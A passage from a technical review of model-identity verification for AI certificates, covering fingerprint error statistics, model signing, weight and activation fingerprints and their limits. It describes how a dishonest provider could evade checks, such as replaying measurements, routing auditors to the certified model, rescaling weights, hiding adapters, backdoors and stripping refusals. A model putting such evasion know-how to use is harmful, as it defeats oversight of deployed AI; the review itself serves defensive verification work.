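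The rule of three also requires independent trials, and comparisons among a few models are not independent. Twenty models can form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and applying the rule to 190 correct results would give an upper limit of about 1.6%. But each model appears in 19 of the pairs. If one model's fingerprint lies close to many others, it can cause up to 19 false acceptances. If the test set contains no such model, all 190 comparisons may be correct even though such models are common elsewhere. At most ten pairs can be formed without using any model twice, and ten correct results are compatible with an error rate as high as about 26%. The full set of 190 may well be more informative than ten independent trials, but it is not equivalent to 190 independent trials.

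*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) measured how misleading it can be to treat pairs as independent when testing software that decides whether two images show the same object or animal. A standard statistical limit that assumes independence should hold in 95% of calibration samples, but in the worst case it failed in 55% of them. The failures follow from the paper's equations. If the items are all about equally easy to confuse, m of them provide as much information as roughly m²/2 independent trials. If a few items resemble many others, the equivalent number of trials grows only in proportion to m. Taking more images of each item does not help when the resemblance belongs to the item itself. By the same reasoning, sending another thousand prompts to each of 20 language models measures those 20 more precisely but provides no information about a twenty-first.

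Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, found that a related problem arises when comparing two methods. They simulated two equally accurate face-matching algorithms on 50 people with five images each. An analyst who ignored that images were reused could wrongly conclude that one algorithm was worse. They recommend confidence intervals that account for the shared images. Developers of model fingerprints could calculate similar intervals.

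Neither study tested language models, for which the difficulty may be greater. Developers often derive many models from one ancestor, so a test set of 20 may contain only a few distinct families. Khazem's method for controlling false acceptances also assumes that the items are a fair sample of those the software will meet later, and that nobody has chosen a look-alike on purpose. A provider trying to evade a check would choose a look-alike, so error rates for accidental substitution can't be assumed to apply to deliberate cheating.

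### Connecting the check to the user's answer

Even a check with low error rates describes only the moment when it ran. A dishonest provider could record the measurements from a genuine model and resend them later. The verifier can prevent this by choosing a new random input each time, so that an old recording no longer matches. A model that changes between checks is harder to catch. Suppose a provider serves a substitute for one hour each day, at an unpredictable time, and a verifier runs one perfect check a day, also at a random time. The chance of catching the provider within 30 days is 1 − (23/24)³⁰, or about 72%. A certificate should therefore state how often verifiers will check and how long a pass remains valid.

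The verifier also has to check the responses that ordinary users receive. Ristea and Mavroudis's threat model includes providers who serve different configurations by region, account type or time, often for innocent reasons such as a gradual release. A dishonest provider could recognise the auditor's account and send only that account's requests to the certified model. The best protection is to check a random sample of the responses sent to ordinary users. The rule of three applies well here because the verifier can make the trials independent. If 300 randomly chosen responses all pass an error-free check, then at 95% confidence no more than about 1% of the responses in that population came from another model.

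All these comparisons depend on the enrolled reference. If an auditor tests one copy of a model and the provider later emails the hash of another, every later check may work correctly and still confirm the wrong model. The auditor should record the reference from the tested copy during the test. The scheme in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* does this by running the audited system on protected hardware, which issues the certificate for the registry when the audit ends. The same survey leaves open what a registry of changing models should store and how anyone would verify its entries.

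Complete independence from the provider is difficult to achieve. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field fails the requirement. Attestation from trusted hardware is stronger, but Ristea and Mavroudis note that it still relies on the provider to set up the hardware correctly and offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Probing a model from outside needs no cooperation, but a provider who recognises the probes can tune a new model to answer them as the old one did. A useful statement of identity evidence would specify whom the user still has to trust, and for what.

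Independence can also conflict with confidentiality. Giving every verifier the weights would be the easiest way to make verification independent, but the weights are a developer's most valuable asset, and a thief could remove a stolen model's safety training. A provider who fears a leak has good reason to refuse the check. A weight commitment avoids handing over the weights, but somebody must still verify that the running model matches it. Even protected hardware may not prevent leaks, since *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* says it is unclear how well its scheme would stop auditors from extracting weights.

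Finally, others need a record that lets them find a verifier's mistakes. It should contain the sameness rule, the enrolled reference, the inputs, the raw measurements, the threshold and the time of the check. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) provides an example for a different question, whether an updated model performs worse than its predecessor. Its audit record includes the tolerance, the final confidence intervals and the point at which testing stopped, and a third party can recompute the verdict from the logged data.

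Publishing every input would help a provider prepare for the next check. For outside probing, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the probes into a public set, which anyone can rerun, and a private set that the verifier changes over time. If the public probes still match and the private ones don't, the provider may have adapted the model to pass. The verifier could release the private probes after retiring them, so that others can examine those results.

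A second examiner's opinion is weaker evidence if they already know the first examiner's result. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, although the Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. According to an account by FBI scientists cited by PCAST, the examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven original points of analysis to fit Mayfield's print. The FBI later began requiring, in certain cases, a second examination by someone who does not know the first result. Verifiers of AI models could do the same, and fix the threshold at enrolment so that neither examiner can adjust it to suit the result they expect.

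## What do checks on the weights themselves establish?

A verifier who can read a provider's model files can hash them and compare the results with the hashes recorded at enrolment. This is probably the easiest identity evidence to obtain, but the matching file may not be the one the provider's computers are running, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the difference matters. Researchers have also developed fingerprints that tolerate harmless differences between sets of weights. Most were designed to settle disputes about ownership, and the properties that make a fingerprint useful in such a dispute can make it unsuitable for certification.

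### How developers sign a model

A language model usually comes as a folder of files. Some hold the weights, and others hold settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing such folders. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it. Someone who downloaded a model from a public hub had no way to tell whether it matched what its developers had trained.

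To sign a model, the developer runs a signing tool on the model's folder. The tool hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs with a secret key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. One signature covers the entire manifest and is stored in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

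To verify the model, a user checks the signature with the developer's public key, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the signature is valid only if all the components match. Genuine weights with an altered settings file would therefore fail verification.

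Anyone who steals a developer's secret key can sign malicious models in the developer's name. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the signing service Sigstore, describes a way to avoid keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the developer or the automated training process and expires soon after it is used to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a company can notice a model that an insider signed without permission.

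Developers can sign a model's contents, and CoSAI also describes signed claims about how a model was made and about its properties, such as its score on a test. An auditor could sign a claim that the model with a certain manifest passed the March safety tests. That claim would be bound, because anyone with the files can confirm which model it concerns.

Some publishers of downloadable models already sign them routinely. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

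### What a match proves

Modelstamp, a small open-source tool for saving and loading models in Python, has unusually clear documentation of its limits. It records a model file's hash and the versions of certain software libraries, and checks both before a program loads the file. Checking first is important because some file formats can run hidden code when opened. Dhekne (2026) writes in *Modelstamp* that a successful check establishes "consistency with the applicable recorded artifact evidence". The check does not establish that the model is harmless, behaves correctly or is safe to load.

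Dhekne tried eight kinds of tampering, and the tool behaved as predicted each time. It rejected an altered model file, an altered hash and two replacements made without the right key. It accepted the other four:

| Tampering that Modelstamp accepted | Why the check passed |
|---|---|
| Replacing a model and its unsigned manifest together | The new hash matches the new file |
| Editing the model's description in an unsigned manifest | The hash covers only the model file |
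| Replacing both, using the shared secret key | Anyone with the key can authenticate a manifest |
| Restoring an older model with its genuine signed manifest | Nothing in the old pair shows that it is out of date |

A certificate can prevent the replacement attacks if the auditor's own record contains the hash. The verifier then ignores any manifest that arrives with the file, so a new or outdated model fails the check. Public-key signatures also solve the shared-key problem, since a verifier can check a signature without being able to forge one.

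Hashing takes little time compared with running a large model. Modelstamp took 3.3 seconds to verify a one-gibibyte file (about 1.07 gigabytes). At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes, which is acceptable when a server starts but far too slow to repeat for every question.

It is harder to show that the checked file produced the answers a user receives. Google (2025) describes the OpenSSF tool as letting users verify that "the model used by the application is exactly the model" its developers created. This is reasonable if the user downloads the model, checks it and runs it. With a hosted service, the provider runs the check and reports the result, so the user has to trust the provider. CoSAI recommends checking the files just before loading them from disk into memory, which reduces the chance of an accidental mismatch but doesn't constrain an operator who controls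 both steps. Replicate's content-hashed versions have the same limit. For stronger assurance, a verifier needs evidence from the running computation, such as trusted hardware's measurement of what the server has loaded.

The software around an unchanged file can also change. In 14 tests, Dhekne saved a model with one set of libraries and checked it with another. The tool, Modelstamp, correctly reported changes to the relevant libraries and ignored unrelated ones. But the tests covered older kinds of machine learning, not the libraries or graphics-chip drivers that typically run language models. By default, Modelstamp warns about a changed library but still loads the model.

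### Different weights that compute the same function

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and it uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An input of 3 becomes 3 × 2 = 6 at the hidden unit. ReLU leaves the 6 unchanged, so the output is 6 × 3 = 18.

Doubling the incoming weight to 4 and halving the outgoing weight to 1.5 gives the same output: 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 × 1.5 = 18. A negative input gives zero in both versions. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying the incoming weight by c and dividing the outgoing weight by c leaves every output unchanged. Computers store numbers in binary, so doubling and halving normally introduce no rounding error, and the outputs of the two versions match to the last bit even though their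 files have unrelated hashes.

Language models allow similar changes. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, multiplies a "query" computed for one token by a "key" computed for another to get a score. In a standard design, doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves every score the same. Anyone can also reorder the hidden units within a layer, as Glukhov pointed out. Ten units have 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a large model has thousands of units in each layer.

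Matching hashes therefore show that two models have the same weights, but models with different hashes can still compute the same function. This strictness is a minor drawback for certification, because an honest provider rarely needs to rescale or reorder a model and can keep the certified file. Changes of file format are more common, and they can give identical weights different hashes. To prevent this, *AI Identification* (2026), which proposes a public registry of models based on hashes of their weights, requires each developer to use a fixed procedure for writing the weights to a file.

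CoSAI expects developers to sign each quantised version separately, which fits the rule that every authorised deployment has its own enrolled reference.

A hash check on the original weights can miss an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights that fine-tunes a model. A common type, LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a typical adapter for it might contain only 131,072, less than 1% as many. If the provider merges the adapter into W, the hash changes and the check fails. But the provider can instead keep the adapter in a separate file and add its effect while the model runs. The original weights then still match their hash, even though users receive answers from a fine-tuned model. The auditor's manifest therefore has to list every file the server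 should load, and the verifier has to confirm that the server loads nothing else.

### Fingerprints that tolerate rewritten weights

In the small network above, the product of the two weights is 6 both before and after the change. A quantity that stays the same like this is called an invariant. HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) uses invariants to recognise a model after somebody has rewritten it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how HuRef derives them from the attention and feed-forward weights and turns them into an image that people can compare by eye.

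Attention shows why this works. If Q and K are the tables that produce queries and keys, the score for tokens x and y is (Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y, ignoring adjustments for token position. The score depends on Q and K only through the product QᵀK, so rewriting them without changing the scores leaves this product unchanged. Researchers usually compare such terms by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.

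Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a simpler measurement. For each layer, they calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention tables, a measure of how widely the weights spread around their average. This gives four sequences with one number per layer. They rescale each sequence to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then measure how closely the sequences of two models correlate.

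Reordering the weights in a table doesn't affect their standard deviation. The rescaling also cancels any factor that applies equally to every layer, which Yoon and colleagues offer as protection against rescaled weights, but it doesn't cancel a factor applied to only one layer. Suppose the query weights in a three-layer model have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If somebody multiplies the first layer's query weights by 4 and divides its key weights by 4, the attention scores stay the same, but the sequence becomes 0.08, 0.03 and 0.04, and its correlation with the original falls from 1 to about −0.76. Someone who copied a model could therefore disguise it from this test without changing how it behaves.

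Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by measuring a property of each table that doesn't depend on its scale. They multiply each table by its transpose to get WᵀW and calculate the eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the table stretches inputs in different directions. They then summarise how quickly the largest eigenvalues fall off, using the formula

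α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀),

where the sum covers the k largest eigenvalues and λ₀ is the next one below them. If the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and k is 2, the sum is ln(8/2) + ln(4/2) ≈ 2.08, and α is about 1.96. Doubling all the weights multiplies every eigenvalue by 4, so the ratios and α stay the same. Reordering the rows or columns has no effect on the eigenvalues at all. Zhang and colleagues record α for seven tables in each layer and compare how two models rank their layers.

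These methods trace a model's ancestry well in most published tests. Zhang and colleagues assigned 98.4% of 128 models to the right one of eight original models, with most errors between two versions of Mistral. *SELF* (2025) compared its own method, also based on eigenvalues, with HuRef on 65 models from seven families. Averaged over all thresholds, the two methods were almost equally good at separating related from unrelated models. But at a threshold that wrongly linked only 1% of unrelated models, HuRef detected 88.8% of related ones and SELF detected 97.9%. The second comparison is more useful to a verifier who needs few false matches.

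Checks on the weights can miss merged models, which combine weights from several parents. On the same benchmark, all the methods missed a model with a very small share of weights from TinyLlama. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), an adapted version of HuRef made no errors on 29 pairs of models. Even if all 29 pairs were independent and tested the same kind of error, a sample this small would leave an error rate of about 10% plausible. The paper leaves merging, fine-tuning designed to defeat the test, and chance matches in large registries for later study.

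### Why an ownership test makes a poor certificate check

Developers of these fingerprints want to show that one model descends from another. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model needs a test that works after the rival has fine-tuned the copy. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fingerprints and watermarks, formally requires an identity signal to withstand ordinary changes, including fine-tuning and quantisation, and counts rejecting a derived model as an error. Most certificates, however, need a test that rejects fine-tuned models.

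| Model that the verifier examines | Right answer in an ownership dispute | Right answer for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The certified model with its units reordered | Match | Match, if the sameness rule allows it |
| An approved 8-bit version | Match | Match |
| A copy with its refusals fine-tuned away | Match | No match |
| A separately trained model | No match | No match |

Researchers have repeatedly presented insensitivity to fine-tuning as a success. Yoon and colleagues report that the patterns in NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct were virtually identical to those in the Llama model NVIDIA built it from, despite extensive training in following instructions. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on financial text scored between 0.995 and 1.000 on four existing fingerprints, including HuRef's invariants. A verifier who used any of these fingerprints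 to check a certificate would almost certainly have accepted the financial model as the original.

Yoon and colleagues also argue that their fingerprint can survive training on trillions of tokens. Their evidence is Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei model whose patterns had an average correlation of 0.927 with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also found a high score for the pair. Yoon and colleagues conclude that Huawei built its model from Qwen, which Huawei has denied. But the case can show that the fingerprint survives so much training only if one already accepts that Pangu descends from Qwen. The Nemotron comparison is better evidence because NVIDIA discloses which model it started from.

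Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with several relatives and rivals. Their results show how the choice of measurement affects which changes a verifier can detect:

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Cosine similarity of the weights | Spectral signature |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5, a fine-tuned version | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version trained further on Chinese | 0.93 | 0.97 |
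| The same model with hidden units reordered | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The same model with 70% of its weights removed | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| The earlier Llama-7B, trained separately | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, from another company | 0.27 | 0.77 |

The spectral signature identifies the reordered model, which a direct comparison of weights misses completely. It also scores the earlier Llama-7B fairly high. Elsewhere in the study, merged models scored only 0.80 to 0.87 against their parents, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject them and accept the unrelated Llama-7B. Assigning a model to the nearest of eight candidates is easier than deciding whether it is close enough to one certified model, so the 98.4% accuracy doesn't apply to certification.

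A stricter threshold would not necessarily solve the problem, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on safety. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in many chat models depend on a single direction in the hidden states, and that editing the weights to remove it largely stops the refusals. In a model like Llama-2-7B, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. If the direction accounts for an average share of the sum of squared weights in each table of weights, removing it takes away 1/4,096 of that sum. The cosine similarity between the old and new tables is then √(1 − 1/4,096), or about 0.9999.

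Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes them much more. With 16 evenly spaced values covering three standard deviations on either side of the average, the typical rounding error is about 12% of a standard deviation, and the similarity falls to about 0.993. More careful quantisation methods reduce this error, but a threshold loose enough to accept this 4-bit copy would easily accept the copy that no longer refuses.

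A verifier who can calculate any of these fingerprints has access to the weights and could hash them instead, so fingerprints are more useful for certification after a hash check has failed. A very low score suggests that the provider has loaded an unrelated model, perhaps by mistake. A high score suggests a modified copy, and the verifier can then compare the two sets of weights table by table to find what changed. Fingerprints could also help a regulator find descendants of a model that has lost its certificate. A high score would not justify keeping the certificate without further tests in any of these cases.

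### Screening deployed models by file similarity

*AI Identification* proposes using similarity for that purpose. Its registry would store a hash of each approved model, and later checks would measure how far the deployed file differed from the registered one. If the difference stayed below a limit set by a regulator or the organisation's own governance body, the model would keep its identity and would not need to be registered again. The paper compares this to a driving licence, which remains valid as its owner's appearance gradually changes.

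The suggested measure is the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance (LZJD), which compares files as strings of bytes. The software reads through each file, extending the current sequence until it is not yet in the collection, then adds it and starts a new one. The distance between two files is one minus the fraction of their distinct sequences that appear in both. For example, the string AABABB produces the sequences A, AB and ABB, while AABAAB produces A, AB, AA and B. They share two of five sequences, so the distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, although the strings differ in only one letter. In longer files, a single change usually has a much smaller effect.

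This distance reflects how much of the file has changed, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Saving a model at 8 bits instead of 16 rewrites the whole file, so an approved low-precision version may look as distant as an unrelated model. But retraining one layer out of 80 leaves almost 99% of the file untouched, so the distance may be small even if the retraining removed the model's refusals or planted a backdoor. An adapter in a separate file would not affect the distance.

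The paper acknowledges much of this. It describes LZJD as a screening signal, not a measure of behaviour or safety, and warns that quantisation, compression and file format changes can affect the result. It gives no numerical threshold and reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how large an LZJD distance fine-tuning typically produces, or whether the distances for harmless and harmful changes overlap.

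Even a well-chosen threshold would add little to the registry's ability to detect changes, because the hash already catches any alteration to the registered weights, as the paper notes. The similarity score can then only be used to accept some of those alterations because they are small. A list of authorised deployments would be safer, but it would mean more work when providers update their models often, and the proposal is meant to reduce that work. If a regulator does use a similarity score, it would be safer to have a high distance trigger a wider set of tests than to cancel tests when the distance is low.

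## Can activation measurements identify a running model?

Activation measurements can probably distinguish many running models. They can also detect some changes that a hash of the stored file misses, because activations depend on the weights in the server's memory and any adapter it has loaded. But the verifier has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and needs genuine readings from a machine that the provider usually controls.

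Researchers have built several fingerprints from activations. Liu and colleagues describe two that help trace a suspect model to its source. DeepJudge calculates several kinds of distance between two models' activations on the same inputs, and REEF compares the geometry of the activations. Coslett's Neural Network Identity Series (2026), a set of thirteen numbered papers and several technical notes, has the more ambitious aim of verifying which model is running.

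### From hidden states to a verdict

Coslett takes the structural measurement during an ordinary forward pass. A hidden state is a list of numbers that, like an arrow, has a length and a direction, and *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* reports that the fingerprint needs both.

An example with invented numbers shows why both could matter. Suppose the certified model gives two tokens the hidden states (3, 4) and (4, 3). Each has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96.

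| Running model | Hidden states | Lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certified model | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 5 and 5 | 0.96 |
| A model with one altered direction | (3, 4) and (5, 0) | 5 and 5 | 0.60 |
| A model with doubled activations | (6, 8) and (8, 6) | 10 and 10 | 0.96 |
| The certified model with its units reordered | (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 0.96 |

A verifier would need the lengths to detect the doubling and the angle to detect the altered direction. Reordering the units would change the file's hash but not the lengths or the angle. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a usable fingerprint has to summarise far more than these two measurements do.

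To enrol a model, the auditor runs it on chosen inputs and stores the activation measurements with the certificate. A later verifier measures the deployed model on the same inputs, calculates its distance d from the enrolled measurements, and accepts the model if d is no greater than a threshold ε. Coslett reports some of the main results as multiples of this threshold. If ε were 0.01, a model at 7.6 times the threshold would have a distance of 0.076.

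The threshold has to leave room for harmless variation, because different chips and serving software can round the same calculation differently.

Coslett also tested whether broad features of a model's architecture could predict its fingerprint, and found that they could not. This matters because the model a provider is most likely to substitute may share the certified model's architecture. If architecture determined the fingerprint, a verifier could not tell the two models apart.

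### Three layers of evidence

The series separates structural evidence from two kinds of evidence that come from a model's output scores. Coslett calls each of the three a layer and argues that a verifier can't use one layer to answer a question that belongs to another.

| Layer | What the verifier measures | Question it can answer | How it responds to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The geometry of hidden states | Which specific model is running? | Stable under "non-destructive" training |
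| Thermodynamic | Statistics of the logits | Is this a genuine neural network? | Nearly the same across 22 tested models |
| Functional | Patterns in the outputs, visible through an API | Did somebody copy this model from another? | Passes to imitators and fades with further training |

The thermodynamic and functional layers both depend on how a model spreads its scores over possible next tokens. A verifier can sort these scores from highest to lowest and measure the gaps between neighbours. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big collections, predicts how the gaps shrink down the list. In a standard version, the average gap after the k-th score is proportional to 1/k, so the gap between the top two scores is on average twice the gap between the second and third. Coslett treats this pattern as a property of language models in general. The functional fingerprint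 uses the residuals, a particular model's departures from the pattern.

The layers are not interchangeable, because a rule that uses only one reading can't distinguish between models that share that reading. A verifier who finds the usual thermodynamic pattern may therefore have good evidence of a real language model, but can't tell which of the 22 it is.

The functional layer has a different weakness. In *The Geometry of Model Theft*, Coslett examined 72 experimental checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). Many came from distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The students' functional fingerprints moved up to 52% of the way towards the teacher's. This shift could help a developer detect copying, but a resemblance to the teacher doesn't show which student is running. Coslett also estimates that days to weeks of continued training can erase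 the trace of distillation.

In another experiment, Coslett tried to make a student's functional fingerprint resemble that of an unrelated decoy, and the fingerprint moved 69.4% of the way there. Coslett calls this spoofing an illusion because distillation was already pushing the student in a direction within 7.8 degrees of the decoy. This may explain the result, but a verifier who sees only the final fingerprint would be equally misled whether the attacker produced the resemblance by skill or by luck.

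### The reported results

The most relevant result for certification comes from *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, which tested published copies of open-weight models with their safety training removed. The copies came from two model families and were made with several tools. Their distances from the originals ranged from 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the acceptance threshold, so the check would have rejected all of them.

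These distances are encouraging, but they come from copies that people had published openly, presumably without trying to evade the instrument. They also don't give the false rejection rate. To estimate that rate, a tester would need to measure genuine copies of the certified models on different chips, with different serving software and at each authorised precision. The paper reports that a "hardened" configuration of the instrument preserved or improved every tested positive across four model families. An instrument can detect every positive and still raise many false alarms, so this result doesn't establish the false rejection rate either.

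Coslett has separately reported no false acceptances among 23 models. Only 11 pairs are possible without using a model twice, and 11 correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%. Even all 253 possible pairs would provide little evidence about the hardest cases unless the 23 models included close relatives, such as a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy.

Coslett's *Beneath the Character* (2026), an essay for a general audience, cites a larger sample of 37 models in four architecture families. It gives the fingerprint's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) as 1.4%. Such stability helps a verifier only if the fingerprints of different models usually differ by much more than that.

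Coslett also ran a test on a live endpoint, using real requests, signed credentials and software that could refuse access. In three scenarios, Coslett replaced the model while the ordinary controls still passed. Depending on the scenario, these controls included the server's health checks, its credentials, the API key and the list of approved files. The structural measurement detected all three substitutions, and the software then denied the requests.

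Each check took 5.7 to 6.7 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 graphics chip with the model already loaded. That is too slow to repeat before every answer but promising for routine monitoring, since one check an hour would occupy the chip for less than 0.2% of the time. The detection rate is much less certain, because a check that missed 60% of substitutions would still catch three out of three about 6% of the time.

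### What the computer-checked proofs cover

Coslett supports the series with proofs in Coq, a program that checks their every logical step. *Beneath the Character* cites 352 theorems with "zero Admitted", meaning none relies on a statement marked as accepted without proof. This is good evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Coq cannot check whether a real neural network satisfies those assumptions.

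The technical note *Gap Invariance* provides a clear example, with five theorems that rest on two named axioms. They concern the gaps between logits. Suppose a model gives three tokens scores of 5, 3 and 2, so that the gaps are 2 and 1. An API may return the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which are about −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The gaps are still 2 and 1, because converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each:

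log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σ exp(zⱼ).

Changing the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor. At a temperature of 2, the gaps in the example become 1 and 0.5.

This result is useful to anyone comparing models through an API, because converting to probabilities cannot distort the gaps. According to the note, the API can still distort them by rounding the numbers or returning only a few tokens. But the theorems don't apply to hidden states, so they don't make the structural fingerprint more reliable.

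Another Coq proof covers the argument that the layers are not interchangeable. It shows that a verifier can't tell apart models whose readings match, but only experiments can show which models those are. If later work found a family of models with unusual thermodynamic statistics, the proof would still be correct, but one of its practical applications would change.

*Beneath the Character* makes the bolder claim that the structural fingerprint is "provably impossible to forge". Any such proof needs an assumption about what a forger can do, and a forger who has the certified weights can reproduce every measurement by copying the file.

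### The comparison with unclonable chips

Coslett calls the protocol an inference-time physical unclonable function, after a technique in hardware security. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between computer chips. Jin and van Dijk, researchers at CWI in Amsterdam, explain that engineers can use these differences to create functions that even a chip's manufacturer cannot clone.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) takes an input called a challenge and gives a response that depends on the individual chip. Before a company ships a chip, it can record a few thousand challenges and responses. To authenticate the chip later, the company sends one of the recorded challenges and compares the new response with the recorded one. It uses each challenge only once, so an eavesdropper can't pass the check by replaying an earlier response.

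A verifier could use activations similarly, with prompts as challenges and hidden-state measurements as responses. The auditor could enrol 3,650 secret prompts and give the verifier ten for each day of the following year. The provider could not prepare by saving answers to a published list, and the verifier would not need the weights, which is an advantage over sending every verifier a copy of the model.

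The comparison fails because nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same random variations, but anyone with access to a weight file can copy it perfectly. The copy should pass, because a safety certificate applies to the weights and the auditor's findings are equally true of the copy. A provider that moves the certified model to a new data centre therefore shouldn't need a new certificate.

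But copying also lets a dishonest provider answer challenges with the certified model while serving users a cheaper one. Fresh, secret prompts don't prevent this, because the genuine model computes the right response to any of them. The provider has the equivalent of a chip's complete blueprint, whereas a person being checked with a PUF normally has only the physical chip.

Even real PUFs have proved easier to imitate than the word "unclonable" suggests. IEEE's *Physical Unclonable Function* explains that a PUF is secure only if nobody can predict new responses from a practical number of old ones. For a design called the arbiter PUF, several thousand recorded challenge-response pairs are enough to train a model that predicts unseen responses accurately. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) traces the weakness of such delay-based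 designs to a nearly linear relationship between challenge and response, and describes a decade-long arms race between designers and attackers.

An activation fingerprint may face a similar arms race. It compresses a very large number of activations into a compact measurement, so many different models could in principle share a fingerprint. Coslett tried to push a model's structural fingerprint towards that of another model in the same family and found it "inert", but qualified this with "in the observed regime". The danger Ristea and Mavroudis see in outside probing is that an attacker can train a model to match the expected outputs. Such an attacker can also train the model to match hidden states.

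### Which harmful changes would pass?

Distillation experiments give the clearest evidence that a structural fingerprint check may accept a retrained model. In all 18 distillation protocols Coslett used, the students' structural measurements stayed within the acceptance threshold. A verifier would therefore have accepted a student certified before distillation, even though training had made its outputs more like another model's.

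The meaning of Coslett's claim depends on what counts as "non-destructive" training. If the term means training that preserves a model's general abilities, it includes much harmful fine-tuning, because someone who wants help with a dangerous task would want to remove the model's refusals but keep its abilities. If it means training that preserves the fingerprint, the claim is true by definition and gives an auditor no information about safety.

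Yet the published copies without safety training all failed by a wide margin. The tools used to make those copies may have disturbed the hidden states more than distillation did. If so, the instrument may be detecting the effects of particular tools, and a model that lost its refusals through gentler training might still pass. Alternatively, losing refusals may always change the hidden states substantially. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning one model in many ways and comparing each copy's distance from the original with its score on the auditor's safety tests.

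Model families may also respond differently to reasoning distillation, as the title of the twelfth paper in the series suggests (*Family-Dependent Response to Reasoning Distillation Across Structural and Functional Identity Layers*). A threshold that suits one family may therefore be too loose or too strict for another, so an auditor would be wise to set one for each certified model.

Some harmful changes seem especially likely to go undetected. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase can have little effect on other prompts, so the measurements may look normal unless the verifier uses that phrase. A small adapter may change the hidden states by less than the threshold. If the instrument reads only some of the layers, it will also miss any change to the weights after the last layer it reads.

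Ordinary updates could also be a problem, because a stable fingerprint might still match after routine further training that changes a model's behaviour. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was training of this kind. A verifier who accepted the updated model as "the same" might have been right about its ancestry, but the earlier safety findings would no longer have reliably predicted its behaviour.

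An accidental scaling error in one of Coslett's experiments suggests that the fingerprint can tolerate large errors. It squeezed the measured values of a very small model into a range of about 1.5 bits, enough for only about three distinct levels, yet the fingerprint still had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its reference. Coslett took this to suggest that relationships between activations may matter more than their size. The result is mixed for a certificate, because the fingerprint barely changed despite a serious error in the computation.

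*Beneath the Character* describes the fingerprint as invariant across "all inputs and deployment conditions". This invariance would prevent false alarms when a provider changes its chips or serving software. But if those conditions include numerical precision, a verifier couldn't tell an authorised 8-bit version from an untested 4-bit one.

### TokenPrint

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026), a separate study, shows in more detail how one fingerprint responds to fine-tuning and quantisation. To trace where language models come from, the researchers tested 32 open-weight models from nine families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Developers had documented how these models were related, so the researchers could compare the fingerprints with those records.

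They gave each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They took this reading at several depths, mainly in a layer close to the end. To turn the hidden state h into something comparable across models, they passed it through the model's own output head, the table of weights W that normally converts the final hidden state into scores:

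z = W · norm(h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a score for each token, as if the model had stopped computing early and had to answer from that layer. The researchers kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

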